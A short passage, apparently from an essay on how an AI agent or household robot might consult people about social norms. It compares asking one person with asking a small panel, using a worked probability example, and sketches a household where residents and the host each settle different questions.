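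Asking several people makes most sense when an action affects many people or when opinion is likely to be divided. It can reveal disagreement that a single answer would hide, but a small panel is still unreliable. If 35% of people would approve an action, one person chosen at random will approve it 35% of the time, and a majority of five people chosen at random will approve it 24% of the time. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating code reviewers so that no one person handles too many of an agent's changes. Rotating the people who answer questions about norms would also bring in more points of view, but the agent would get less consistent answers.

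A household could combine these approaches. The residents could agree in advance that the robot stays away from anyone in mourning, and the host could answer its questions about ordinary visits. The host can decide how clean the floor should be, but only the guests know whether the noise bothers them.
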